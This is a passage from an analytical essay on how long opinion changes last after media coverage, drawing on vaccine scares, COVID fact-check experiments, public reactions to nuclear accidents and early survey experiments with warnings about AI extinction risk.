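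A tenth is plausible, since about 15% of the effect of a conversation with an AI model remained after ten months. This remainder is the most important number for the accumulation view, but no ordinary experiment on a single article can measure it. When about half of people support a law, the standard deviation is 50 percentage points, so a remainder of 0.2 points is 0.004 standard deviations. By the rule of thumb from Haaland and colleagues, an experiment would need about a million people per group to detect it, far more than the tens of thousands that Baum and colleagues already considered infeasible.

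The five-wave climate experiment gives the most direct evidence about whether repetition makes changes last, and it is discouraging. Three messages had a much larger effect than one after a week, but no larger effect after eight weeks. In the model, 0.6 points of the change would last after three exposures and 0.2 points after one. The experiment could not have detected a difference that small, so it is evidence against a large lasting effect from each repetition, but not against the small one in the model.

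The model probably overstates the effect of repetition, because it assumes that people learn as much from the sixtieth month of coverage as from the first. If each month's lasting effect is 10% smaller than the previous month's, the effects add up to at most 0.2/0.1 = 2 points, however long the campaign continues. New facts might prevent this decline, but repeating the same warning probably would not. The model also counts only people who see the coverage. If one person in ten sees it, the national figures are a tenth as large, and a year of coverage leaves a lasting change of 0.24 points.

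Suppose that critics of the law also get coverage every month, which lowers support by 1 point, that this effect fades at the same rate, and that neither side's coverage has a permanent effect. While both continue, support levels off at (2 − 1)/(1 − 0.5) = 2 points above where it started. If the warnings stop and the criticism continues, support returns to its starting level after one month and falls 1 point below it after two. It then approaches 2 points below, the same level it would have approached without any warnings.

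## Whether vaccine scares and reassurances outlast the news

Health services record vaccinations, so researchers can check what people did after a scare or a reassurance as well as what they told a survey. The two can differ because a worried parent may still have a child vaccinated, and a parent without doubts may miss the appointment. Even if alarm and reassurance fade at the same speed, their effects on vaccination may last for very different lengths of time, because a parent who refuses a vaccination can accept it later but nobody can undo one.

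### Reassurance during the COVID-19 pandemic

In 2020 and early 2021, political scientists tested fact-checks about COVID-19 in the United States, Great Britain and Canada. Some participants read four articles debunking false claims, for example that antibiotics cure the disease or that China created the virus as a weapon. Others read four articles on unrelated subjects. The fact-checks lowered the claims' average accuracy rating, on a four-point scale, by 0.23 points in the United States, 0.25 in Britain and about 0.15 in Canada.

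The researchers questioned about 2,400 Americans again after roughly a month and 3,100 Britons after two months, and could no longer detect an effect in either country. Given the margins of error, at most about a quarter of the initial effect could have remained in the United States and a third in Britain. If the effect faded at a constant rate, its half-life in the United States was two weeks at most. Some people read the same fact-checks in both surveys, with no detectable extra benefit. The researchers suggest that the amount of other news about the pandemic may have overwhelmed the corrections.

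Bartoš, Bauer and colleagues found a much longer-lasting effect in the Czech Republic (*Communicating doctors' consensus persistently increases COVID-19 vaccinations*, 2022). They surveyed 9,650 doctors, 89% of whom trusted the approved vaccines. Then they asked 2,101 adults to guess that percentage. The average guess was 61% and the most common was 50%, perhaps because journalists often give a supportive expert and a sceptical one equal time. In March 2021, the researchers showed half of the adults three charts of the doctors' answers. They surveyed everyone 11 more times through November, and 86% took part in the last survey.

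Few people could get a vaccine in March. By July, when every adult could, those who had seen the charts were about 4 percentage points more likely to have had at least one dose, and the gap remained in November. The margin of error on that gap is around 3 points either way. By November, 70 to 75% of the control group had had a dose, so the charts reduced the number of unvaccinated people by about a seventh. People do not seem to have lied about being vaccinated, since only two contradicted themselves when a different survey company asked.

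### Why the Czech effect lasted

The gap lasted partly because someone who had a dose in June still counted as vaccinated in November, even if they had forgotten about the doctors. The gap could have closed only if the control group had caught up, which didn't happen despite government campaigns, restrictions on unvaccinated people and a severe wave of infections that November.

But most participants had to wait two to four months before they could get vaccinated. Right after they saw the charts, the share who intended to do so was about 3 points higher than in the control group. If that effect had halved every month, 0.75 points would have remained in mid-May and 0.2 points in mid-July. The 4-point gap in actual vaccinations makes such rapid fading unlikely.

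Bartoš and colleagues suggest that "90% of doctors trust the vaccines" is easy to remember, and that knowing it gives people less reason to look for other opinions. Their evidence on beliefs is weaker than their evidence on vaccinations. Two weeks after seeing charts of doctors' views, people estimated doctors' trust only 5 points higher than the control group did, although the average guess had been 28 points too low. Many had apparently not believed the charts or had already forgotten them.

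In September and November, people who had seen the charts were also about 4 percentage points more likely to want a booster. This gap may result from the gap in first doses rather than a lasting change of attitude, because people who have refused a first dose are unlikely to want a booster.

Facts about what other people think don't always have this effect. *Minimal effects from injunctive norm and contentiousness treatments on COVID-19 vaccine intentions* reports that telling people in Britain, Canada and the US state of New Hampshire how the public felt about vaccination barely changed their plans to get vaccinated. Agreement among experts may matter more than public opinion, but the evidence on that is mixed too. *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines* reports that telling people about expert agreement increased their support, but its American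 sample was small and unrepresentative. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence on the link between the perception of scientific consensus and support for vaccination*, based on studies from December 2021, reports a strong correlation between seeing agreement among scientists and supporting vaccination, but no evidence that one causes the other. By then vaccines had been widely available for months, and many of those still unvaccinated had probably made up their minds, whereas the Czech participants learned what doctors thought before most of them had to decide.

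### Can a correction do harm after a week?

In *Misinformation lingers in memory*, Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala (2017) found something worse than fading among 120 students from universities in Edinburgh and Naples. One group read ten myths about vaccines, each next to the facts. Another saw charts comparing the risks of measles, mumps and rubella with those of the combined MMR vaccine. A third saw photographs of unvaccinated children with these diseases, and a control group read about avoiding medical errors.

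Over the following week, belief that vaccines cause autism rose 1.1 points on a five-point scale in the group that had read the myths and facts. They ended up 0.8 points above the control group and were also less willing to vaccinate a future child. Among the students who had seen the photographs, expectations of side effects from the vaccine rose 1.6 points on a six-point scale. Pluviano and colleagues suggest that people forget a correction, while rereading the myth makes it seem truer, as repetition did for claims about climate change.

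This was weak evidence, with about 30 students in each group and one question for each belief, and a larger experiment contradicted it. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) gave the same materials to 380 people in the UK and asked seven questions about each belief. Nothing they tested increased false beliefs, immediately or a week later. The myths-and-facts material made people less worried about side effects and less likely to believe that vaccines are linked to autism. The test statistics imply that about two thirds of the effect on worry and 85% of the effect on the autism belief remained after a week, although by then neither was clearly different from zero. The control group also became less concerned about vaccines during the study, so a survey without a control group would have overstated the benefit.

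However, the myths and facts had no detectable effect on people's willingness to vaccinate a child. A correction can even weaken a false belief while making some people less willing to vaccinate. *Going with the Grain of Cognition* describes an experiment by Nyhan and colleagues in which American parents read an official statement that MMR does not cause autism. Fewer of them then believed in the link, but those who had been most hostile to vaccines became less willing to vaccinate.

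### The MMR scare in England

In February 1998 the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in the medical journal *The Lancet* that suggested a link between the MMR vaccine, bowel disease and autism. Later research found no link, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010. The table shows the percentage of children in England who had received the vaccine by their second birthday. The last figure comes from the government's *Highest MMR vaccine coverage in 25 years* (2013), and the others come from a minister's written answer to the UK Parliament.

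| Year (April to March) | MMR uptake | Change from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–97 | 91.5% | −0.4 |
| 1997–98 | 90.8% | −0.7 |
| 1998–99 | 88.3% | −2.5 |
| 1999–2000 | 87.6% | −0.7 |
| 2000–01 | 87.4% | −0.2 |
| 2001–02 | 84.1% | −3.3 |
| 2002–03 | 81.8% | −2.3 |
| 2003–04 | 79.9% | −1.9 |

Uptake fell by 2.5 points in the first full year after the paper, changed little for two years, and then fell by another 7.5 points over three years. Children become eligible for MMR around their first birthday, so most of those in the last row were due to have it in 2002 and early 2003. According to Spiked's *Anti-MMR mania* (2008), a campaign for separate measles, mumps and rubella vaccines was at its height in 2002, when the media researcher Tammy Boyce studied six months of coverage. Most of the fall therefore came years after the original news, while the controversy was still getting a lot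 of attention. This suggests that repeated coverage kept renewing the alarm, although annual figures can't separate the effect of coverage from that of conversations between parents.

Official reassurance about MMR may have carried little weight because of the earlier scandal over BSE ("mad cow disease"). Hargreaves, Lewis and Speers note in *The media and public understanding of the MMR controversy* that people often compared MMR with BSE, a risk that the government and mainstream scientists had at first denied.

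Better-educated parents reacted most to the scare. In *Anatomy of a health scare*, Anderberg, Chevalier and Wadsworth (2011) found that these parents had been more likely than others to choose MMR before the scare, but became less likely to as it unfolded. One theory is that educated people are healthier because they absorb health news faster, but in this case the news was wrong. Some parents paid for separate vaccines instead. Official statistics leave these out, so slightly more children were protected against measles than the table suggests.

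The scare did not lead to a general refusal of vaccines. Uptake of the other routine vaccines by the second birthday was 93 to 94% in each of the five years from 2003–04, according to the NHS Information Centre's *NHS Immunisation Statistics, England, 2007-08*.

### How uptake recovered

The recovery began earlier than the annual figures suggest. In October 2003, Nursery World's *MMR jab* (2003) reported that uptake among 16-month-olds had risen by 6.6% between March and August. The public health minister took this as a sign of "renewed confidence" among parents, but uptake doesn't measure confidence, and some parents may have stayed worried about the vaccine but decided that measles was the greater danger.

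By 2006–07 MMR uptake had reached 85%, and it stayed there for two more years. A national catch-up campaign for children who had missed a dose began in August 2008. Uptake then rose to 88.2% in 2009–10 and 92.3% in 2012–13, the highest since the vaccine was introduced in 1988. The scare had lowered uptake by 11.6 points from its 1996–97 level. England regained 44% of that loss within three years of the low point and all of it within nine.

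The timing of the recovery is consistent with the end of the coverage causing the first part and the campaign causing the second, but other explanations are possible. NHS Digital's *NHS Immunisation Statistics, England, 2008-09* shows that among the older children the campaign was meant to reach, the share who had had both doses by their fifth birthday rose from 74% to 78% in a year, and from 49% to 63% in London. But London's health services had been struggling with new computer systems, so better records may explain part of the rise. A smaller campaign also ran in London in 2004, before most of the early recovery, and may have contributed to it.

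A measles outbreak could raise vaccination rates faster than a campaign. Wales had an outbreak from November 2012 to July 2013. In the following quarter, measles vaccine uptake among Welsh two-year-olds was 98.4%, up 2.5 points from the quarter before, according to Health Protection Report's *Quarterly vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to five years* (2013). These children had been due their first dose before the outbreak, so some of their parents had waited and then had them vaccinated. The report attributes the rise to both health services' efforts and parents' greater awareness of measles.

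These figures cover a new group of parents each year. Few parents of two-year-olds in 2012–13 had faced the same decision in 2002. Uptake could therefore have recovered fully even if no frightened parent had changed their mind.

Some of the frightened parents did vaccinate their children later. For the 2013 catch-up campaign, the government's *Ready reckoner background document* estimated that about 335,000 children born in England between 1997 and 2003 had still had no dose of MMR. Of these, 56,000 were born in 2001, about a tenth of that year's roughly 560,000 births. About a fifth of children born around that time had been unvaccinated at their second birthday. If both figures are about right, half of the families who had not accepted the vaccine by that age did so in the next ten years. The other children remained at risk of measles into their teens, long after news coverage had faded,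 although some of them would have missed the vaccine even without the scare.

### A faster recovery in Denmark

Denmark had a sharper scare over the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers. The government had offered the vaccine free to 12-year-old girls since 2009, and about nine in ten girls in the early groups got it. From 2013 the Danish media reported more and more suspected side effects, and in March 2015 the broadcaster TV 2 showed a documentary about girls who believed the vaccine had made them ill. A European review later that year found no evidence that it caused their conditions, but uptake among newly eligible girls had already fallen to less than half.

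In May 2017 the Danish health authority, the country's main cancer charity and its medical association began a joint campaign, and vaccinations rose sharply within the year. The campaign began about two years after the documentary, whereas England's first national MMR campaign after the scare came ten years after Wakefield's paper. The shorter delay may be why Danish uptake recovered faster. But the tone of Danish news coverage also changed during this period, and comparing only two countries can't show how much each change contributed.

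The two scares don't show that alarm lasts longer in people's minds than reassurance, because parents heard the warnings about MMR for years, whereas participants in the COVID-19 experiment read the fact-checks once or twice. The difference in what people did is easier to explain. Reassurance has a permanent effect if it reaches people shortly before they can get the vaccine. Alarm may only delay vaccination unless it is renewed for as long as the vaccine is on offer.

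### Uptake in 2026

MMR uptake by the second birthday in England peaked at 92.7% in 2013–14 and has since fallen to the level of the early scare years. It was 87.9% in the year to March 2026, according to the UK Health Security Agency's annual report *Vaccination coverage statistics for children aged up to 5 years, England* (2026). That is 1 percentage point lower than a year earlier and slightly lower than in 1998–99, the first full year after Wakefield's paper.

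Uptake of other childhood vaccines has fallen in recent years along with MMR (House of Commons Library, 2025), so the fall in MMR uptake may not mean that the scare has returned. The table compares uptake by the second birthday for MMR and for the main combined vaccine for babies, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus, whooping cough and other diseases.

| Year | MMR | Main baby vaccine | Gap (points) |
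|---|---|---|---|
| 2003–04 | 79.9% | 93–94% | About 14 |
| 2007–08 | 85% | 94% | 9 |
| 2009–10 | 88.2% | 95.3% | 7 |
| 2017–18 | 91.2% | 95.1% | 4 |
| 2025–26 | 87.9% | 92.3% | 4 |

Some gap is normal because children become eligible for MMR later and have less time to get it before they turn two. The gap has hardly changed since 2017–18, so the recent fall seems to come from something that affects all vaccines, such as difficulty getting appointments or a broader loss of trust.

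The social pattern of MMR uptake has also changed. During the scare, educated parents turned away from MMR fastest. In 2025–26, uptake was lower in deprived areas, at 84.3% in the 30 most deprived local authorities in England and 91.0% in the 30 least deprived. Many of the missed vaccinations are also given later, since 92.1% of five-year-olds had had a first dose.

*Parents urged to vaccinate children at the right time to protect them* (2026) describes another government campaign to reverse the decline, launched in February 2026. The latest figures for two-year-olds are too early to show its full effect, because those children first became eligible for MMR before April 2025. The figures also don't measure how many parents still suspect a link with autism, since parents who half-believe in the link can still accept the vaccine and others can miss the appointment without ever having heard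 of Wakefield.

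## Whether nuclear accidents changed opinion for good

The MMR scare began with a false claim and took years of coverage to peak. A reactor accident is a real event that almost everyone hears about within days, and journalists cover it for months. If the effect of one article fades because people hear nothing more about the subject, the effect of an accident should last much longer. Pollsters tracked opinion through the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

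### Three Mile Island, 1979

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, with no apparent damage to anyone's health. The pollster Harris was already asking Americans regularly whether they favoured building more nuclear power plants. *Public opinion and nuclear power before and after Three Mile Island*, a review of more than 40 polls by the research institute Resources for the Future, reports that supporters led opponents by 26 percentage points before the accident and by 1 point shortly after it. By August their lead was back to 19 points. An official commission published its report on the accident in late October, and opponents led in two polls that autumn. By January 1980 supporters were ahead again, by 12 points.

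If the initial effect was the 25-point fall in the lead, 28% of it remained in August, more than 100% in two of the autumn polls, and 56% in January. The August poll alone would have suggested that most of the effect was gone. The lead fell again in autumn, which suggests that concern returned when the accident returned to the news, as the fading view predicts. However, these polls had no control group, and a lead has almost twice the sampling error of a single percentage.

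Support for new plants fell much more than belief in their safety did. In the week after the accident, 30% of Americans called nuclear plants "not so safe", only 2 points more than in October 1978. Many people apparently already knew about the danger and gave it more weight once it was in the headlines, so in Coppock's terms the accident worked more like a reminder than like new information.

When polls are years apart, readers can mistake a change that came before an accident for an effect of it. Gallup links a sharp rise in opposition to local nuclear plants between 1976 and 1986 to both Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. But Harris found Americans opposed to a plant in their own community by 56% to 35% in October 1978, five months before Three Mile Island, and a newspaper and television poll found almost no change just after that accident.

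Supporters of nuclear power never regained their old lead over opponents. *Public opinion and nuclear energy*, a book on American attitudes, reports that they were only 5 to 10 percentage points ahead in mid-1981.

### Chernobyl, 1986

The explosion at the Chernobyl plant in Soviet Ukraine in April 1986 killed 31 people at first and spread radioactive fallout across Europe. *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (Hohenemser and Renn, 1988) compared national polls from just before the accident, just after it and a year later. Opposition to nuclear power rose in every country and was still above its old level a year later. In Yugoslavia, it rose from 42% to 78% in three months. A year after the accident, it was still 24 points above its old level, so two thirds of the rise remained.

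In the United States, Chernobyl seems to have turned doubt into lasting opposition to new nuclear plants. HuffPost's *Energy Solution or Accident Waiting to Happen*, a review of old polls by the Roper Center archive, puts opposition after the accident at 62%, the first majority against building more. Rosa (2001), in *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power*, reports that 60% were still opposed in March 1999. Such a lasting effect would be surprising if people soon forget bad news, but other causes could have kept opposition high without Chernobyl. Rosa also blames misleading claims by the industry, the unsolved problem of nuclear waste and falling trust in institutions.

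The result also depends on the survey question. By the early 1990s, strong majorities of Americans supported using nuclear energy as one source of electricity, though most opposed new plants. In April 1986, 47% of those who opposed new plants wanted the existing ones to keep running, while 45% wanted them shut down.

These polls questioned different people each time. For *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl* (1989), the psychologist Bas Verplanken questioned the same Dutch citizens two months before the accident and again one, six and 19 months after it. They had become more hostile to nuclear energy at one month and had softened by six months, which would have looked like ordinary fading if the study had ended there. At 19 months they were more hostile than in any earlier survey, which means a retention ratio above 1.

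The participants' estimates of the danger never fell back. After Chernobyl they thought a catastrophic accident at a Dutch plant was far more likely than before, and their estimates kept rising until the end of 1987. Their view of the benefits did not change at first but later worsened. Forgetting can't explain these changes, but people may have kept learning from the public debate about nuclear power. Without a comparison group, Verplanken could not separate the effect of that debate from a delayed effect of the accident.

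Verplanken also found only a weak link between how much people said they had changed their minds and how much their answers had changed. Polls that ask people whether an accident affected them are therefore a doubtful measure of how many changed their views. In such polls, 42% of Americans said after Three Mile Island that it had made them less inclined to support nuclear power, and 38% said after Fukushima that they had become less likely to support new plants.

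In *The stability of nuclear attitudes after Chernobyl*, Midden and Verplanken followed 286 people through five surveys from December 1986 to October 1988. The group's average attitude changed much less than individual attitudes did. Supporters of nuclear power changed their answers more than opponents did, and had more mixed feelings about its risks and benefits. All five surveys took place after the accident, so they can't show how much it had initially changed people's attitudes.

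### Fukushima, 2011

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, surveyed people in German-speaking Switzerland by post in autumn 2010, immediately after the accident, and in October 2011. Among the 463 people who answered all three surveys, acceptance of nuclear power fell moderately on average, and those who had been more favourable than others before the accident mostly remained so. People who answer three postal surveys on energy may hold firmer views than the rest of the public, so opinion among the public could have changed more.

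The best estimate of the initial effect comes from a large household survey in Germany. In *Natural Disaster, Environmental Concerns, Well-Being and Policy Action*, Goebel, Krekel and colleagues (2014) studied 10,089 people who were interviewed for the survey in both 2010 and 2011. About half gave their 2011 interview before the accident and half after it. The interview dates were unrelated to the tsunami, so the early group can serve as a control group.

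After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, the share of people in Germany who were "very concerned" about environmental protection rose by 6 to 7 percentage points, from about 28%, then started to fall after six weeks. On 30 May the government announced that it would close the eight oldest reactors permanently and phase out the others by 2022. Concern then dropped sharply, to no more than its level before the accident, and it was no higher in 2012. Worry about jobs, health, crime and the economy showed no similar rise and fall, so the accident had not simply made people more worried in general.

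Concern disappeared within three months, but forgetting was probably only part of the reason, because the government had also promised to phase out nuclear power. After the announcement, concern fell about twice as much among people whose nearest reactor was one of the eight oldest. Goebel and colleagues conclude that the phase-out itself calmed people.

Their supporting comparisons are less convincing. After Chernobyl, which led to no phase-out, the share of Germans who were very concerned rose by 10 to 12 points and was still up by 4 to 10 points from 1987 to 1989. Coverage in a leading German newspaper died down as quickly as it did after Fukushima in 2011, so a difference in coverage doesn't seem to explain why concern lasted longer. But Chernobyl's fallout reached Germany, while Fukushima's did no harm there. Hofrichter and Reif (1990) also report in *Evolution of Environmental Attitudes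 in the European Community* that environmental issues were becoming more important to people throughout the Community during the 1980s, so concern might have risen without Chernobyl.

In Switzerland, the other comparison country, the share of people who ranked environmental protection above economic growth was 1.8 percentage points higher in the autumn and winter after Fukushima than two years earlier. Goebel and colleagues take this as a sign that concern lasts when no policy relieves it, but they also list Switzerland among the countries phasing out nuclear power. In Britain they could test only life satisfaction and happiness, which did not change.

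People's purchases changed for longer than their worries did. Goebel and colleagues cite figures from Check24, a German price-comparison company, on customers switching electricity supplier. The share choosing a renewable tariff was 37% before Fukushima, 74% immediately afterwards and 64% a year later. Almost three quarters of the rise remained after a year, though better offers on renewable tariffs could explain some of it. The phase-out law also stayed in force after the concern that had prompted it faded.

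The table compares the accidents for which there are at least two later measurements.

| Accident and country | Outcome | First change | Later change | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, United States | Lead of supporters of new plants | −25 points, shortly after | −14 points, 9 months | 56% |
| Chernobyl, Yugoslavia | Opposition to nuclear power | +36 points, 3 months | +24 points, 1 year | 67% |
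| Chernobyl, Netherlands | Attitude to nuclear energy | More hostile, 1 month | Even more hostile, 19 months | Over 100% |
| Fukushima, Germany | Very concerned about the environment | +6 to 7 points, first weeks | About 0, 2012 | About 0% |
| Fukushima, Germany | Renewable tariff among customers changing supplier | +37 points, shortly after | +27 points, 1 year | 73% |

These changes in opinion after nuclear accidents lasted longer than those produced by most news articles, except for the change in Germans' concern. But only the data on German concern had anything like a control group, and only for the first weeks.

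### Why countries reacted differently

Hohenemser and Renn suggest that opposition rose more in some countries than in others after Chernobyl because people there received more radiation. The table shows five countries, with the average dose Hohenemser and Renn expected a person to receive over 50 years.

| Country | Rise in opposition (points) | Average dose (millisieverts) |
|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 36 | 3.5 |
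| Finland | About 30 | 0.83 |
| Greece | About 30 | 0.48 |
| France | 12 | 0.22 |
| United States | 6 | 0.004 |

Across all the countries studied, the link between fallout and the change in opinion was too strong to be due to chance. The paper calls the public's response surprisingly rational because it was roughly in proportion to exposure. But opinion may also have changed more in some countries because fewer people there opposed nuclear power to begin with. Before the accident, 28% of Greeks opposed it, the lowest share in any of the countries, compared with 65% of Britons, the highest. Countries with more fallout were also generally closer to the accident, and their governments took more protective measures, which would have worried people too.

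Prior attitudes seem to have influenced how opinion changed in European countries after Fukushima. Radiation can't explain why the countries differed. Siegrist and Visschers found that people's views before the accident strongly influenced how they judged plans for more or less nuclear power afterwards. *Reconciling nuclear risk* describes smaller or more temporary changes in Sweden, France and Britain, where supporters stayed positive despite the news. In Germany, concern did not rise among Green Party supporters, probably because so many were already very concerned.

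The same accident can confirm opposite opinions. After Three Mile Island, some Americans were reassured because the emergency systems had worked, while others thought only luck had prevented a catastrophe. *Effects of the Chernobyl accident on public perceptions*, based on a small American panel, reports that a major accident can make people feel less threatened.

Trust also affects how people interpret an accident. *Risk Perception of Nuclear Energy After Fukushima* (Kristiansen, Bonfadelli and Kovic, 2018) cites Swiss research in which trust shaped how people saw the risks and benefits of nuclear power, which in turn shaped whether they accepted it. But distrust is not enough to turn a country against the technology. After Chernobyl, 63% of French people thought their government was not telling the truth, yet opposition rose by only 12 points. After Three Mile Island, most Americans accused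 the plant's operator of hiding the danger, but supporters of new plants still regained their lead.

Political parties may explain why Germany reacted so strongly. The Greens had campaigned for a phase-out of nuclear power since the early 1980s and had helped to govern from 1998 to 2005. When the Fukushima accident created an opportunity to change policy, voters already knew the proposal, and 62% had supported it the previous August. That share rose to 71% within days. The Greens gained 1.7 points in support, and a conservative government soon adopted their main policy. This explanation is plausible, but Germany also differs from Britain and France in many other ways.

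An explanation that fits four or five countries is easy to find. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* tested several explanations, including distance from Japan, press freedom and whether a country already had nuclear power, using data on more than 23,000 people in 41 countries. It concluded that earlier research had misunderstood how national circumstances affected the change in opinion.

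### Why support recovered

Americans are now much more favourable to nuclear power than they were after Chernobyl. Bisconti Research (2026), a pollster with links to the nuclear industry, found 77% in favour and 23% against. In the same pollster's surveys from the 1980s and 1990s, about half were in favour, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Energy and Public Opinion*. In 2026, 30% were strongly in favour and 5% strongly against, so most people did not feel strongly either way.

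Other pollsters also report rising support for nuclear power, but at lower levels. Gallup found 55% in favour in 2023, the most since 2012, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Recent surveys confirm high levels of U.S. nuclear support* (2025). By mid-2025, four new surveys had found support near its record high, though they differed widely in the details. In another survey series run by researchers at Stanford University and Resources for the Future, support rose from 33% in 2013 to 44% in 2024.

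Gallup recorded its first majority against nuclear energy five years after Fukushima. Support should have climbed steadily from 2011 if Americans had simply been forgetting the accident. Common Dreams (2016) reports that opposition rose from 43% to 54% in a single year, and that support among Republicans fell from 68% to 53%. By 2019 the public was evenly split, at 49% on each side (Gallup, 2019). The earlier 11-point rise came in a year without a major accident, yet it was larger than the 6-point rise in American opposition that Hohenemser and Renn recorded after Chernobyl. It is therefore hard to attribute a change over several years to the fading effect of one accident.

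Support can also change while belief in the danger stays the same. The Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Is Increasingly Ambivalent Toward Nuclear Power, Poll Says* reports that half of Americans thought a serious accident at a US plant was likely, the same share as ten years earlier. Over those ten years, support for nuclear energy fell from 55% to 45%.

One explanation is that people accept the risk when they think they need the electricity. Bisconti Research's *Talking about Nuclear Power Plant Safety* argues that this perceived need has affected American attitudes more than accidents have. The nuclear industry has an interest in that conclusion, but other evidence is consistent with it. The Three Mile Island accident happened during an energy crisis that Americans ranked as the country's second-biggest problem, after inflation, which may have limited the loss of support for nuclear power.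 Pew Research Center notes that technology companies now want electricity from closed nuclear plants, including Three Mile Island.

Germans also changed their minds about nuclear power after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and gas prices soared. In 2011, 71% had wanted a complete phase-out. In April 2023, as the last three German reactors closed, 59% told the pollster Infratest Dimap that the phase-out was wrong, and 34% that it was right. Higher energy prices could have changed people's minds even if they still remembered Fukushima well.

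Climate policy is another possible reason. In a March 1999 poll, 26% of Americans favoured building more nuclear plants, but 42% were in favour when asked about nuclear power as a way to deal with the pollution that causes climate change. Many people had not made this connection, and even in the 2010s 44% of Americans believed that nuclear plants contributed to global warming. As more people learn that nuclear plants emit very little greenhouse gas, support could rise even if nobody feels any safer.

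Nobody under 40 was alive when Chernobyl exploded, so national support for nuclear power could recover even if everyone who remembers the accident kept the same opinion. As with the recovery in MMR uptake, yearly figures can't separate the effects of forgetting and of younger people replacing older ones.

Some attitudes also recover more than others. *The changing risk perception towards nuclear power in China* reports a survey taken three years after Fukushima in an area where the researchers had already studied opinion. Fear of nuclear power had partly subsided, but people were still more opposed to a plant in their own city than before the accident, and much less willing to tolerate even minor incidents.

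### Can an accident stand in for an article?

An accident should affect opinion for longer than an article does. Readers can dismiss a warning as speculation, but it is harder to dismiss an explosion that has happened, such as the one at Chernobyl. An accident is also vivid, so it is easy to recall. Journalists remind the public of it when an inquiry reports, when another reactor fails and on anniversaries. Some polls are also timed to anniversaries, when concern may be unusually high.

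Coverage after an accident, however, includes both favorable and unfavorable stories. Kristiansen and colleagues note that in Switzerland, stories about the drawbacks of nuclear energy remained common after Fukushima, but stories about its benefits also returned to roughly their earlier level. An accident also changes government policy, as it did in Germany, and a new policy can reduce concern or start a new argument. A panel experiment that follows people after they read an article avoids these complications.

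For these reasons, how long opinion stays changed after an accident is a poor guide to how long it will stay changed after a warning issued before any disaster. People who issue such a warning can't point to harm that has already happened, and journalists have less reason to return to the story. The warning's effect will probably fade more like that of an op-ed or a climate article. German concern was no higher a year after a reactor disaster that received months of coverage than it had been before, so campaigners should not expect a single frightening report to have a more lasting effect.

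An early warning might still affect how people react to a later accident, even if follow-up surveys before the accident suggest that its effect has faded. People interpret an accident through the opinions they already hold, so someone who has read a warning may see the first accident as proof of a wider danger, while someone who hasn't may see it as a freak event. Nobody has tested this by giving warnings to randomly chosen people before a disaster. A warning could also weaken the campaigners' case, because a widely predicted accident that hurts nobody, as at Three Mile Island, gives sceptics a reason to say that the safeguards work.

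## What experiments with warnings about AI have found

Since 2022, researchers have tested warnings about AI on more than 10,000 people. A single article or video usually makes people slightly more worried about a catastrophe, but there is less evidence that it changes the policies they want. Nobody knows how long the worry lasts, because no published experiment appears to have asked people about AI's dangers again days or weeks after warning them.

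### Before and after a warning

In December 2022 the Existential Risk Observatory recruited 500 American and Dutch adults in ten groups of 50. Each group saw one item, such as a Vox article or a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears. Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century, both before and after seeing the item. The average estimate rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

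In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven newer items on 350 Americans and added a question asking them to rate their concern from 0 to 10. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points, least for a Fox News video and most for items from CNN and *The Economist*.

Neither study had a control group. Participants answered the same questions before and after a warning in one sitting, so they could easily guess which way their answers were supposed to move. The Observatory also asked them before and after the warning for its usual list of three possible causes of human extinction. On average, 40% of people in the first study added AI to the list or moved it up. Asking for the list minutes after a warning comes close to testing whether people remember the warning. Asking again a month later, without mentioning AI, would have been a good way to measure persistence, but the Observatory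 acknowledges in both reports that it did not study how long the effects lasted.

The second report overstates how fast awareness was growing. The share of people who named AI before seeing any item rose from 6.9% in December to 12.3% in April, which the Observatory calls growth of 178%. The April figure is 178% of the December figure, so the growth was 78%.

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive, because awareness rose among 52% of people who saw the *Economist* item and about 30% of those who saw the Fox News one. With 50 people per item, that 22-point gap has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the largest gap among seven items will often be large by chance. The items also differed in their arguments and speakers, which could also explain the gap.

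A longer warning had a similar effect on a very different audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports surveys of people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes and then answered questions and objections for about 50. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, although 61% did not change their answer.

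The 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points on average. Those who had heard a great deal raised theirs by 3, and the ten self-described experts lowered theirs by 4, though only two of them changed their answer. A warning plausibly has more effect on people who haven't heard it before, which could explain this pattern. Another possible explanation is that Kestin and Soares asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when someone who had just learned a lot might decide that they had known little. The audience had also chosen to come, and may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker who was still in the room.

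More information doesn't always increase concern. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., describes an October 2025 survey of 403 Americans by the website Clearer Thinking. Participants rated their general concern about AI before and after reading about 16 dangers, ranging from deepfakes to superintelligence, and their concern did not increase. At the start, 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, so many had little room to become more concerned.

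In *Effective AI Outreach*, by contrast, 79% of participants in a pilot study said that about three minutes of reading had made them more concerned. The results may differ mainly because Clearer Thinking asked people twice how concerned they were, while the pilot asked them whether their concern had changed. After Chernobyl, Verplanken found that people's own accounts of how much their views had changed were only weakly related to the change in their answers.

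### Experiments with a comparison group

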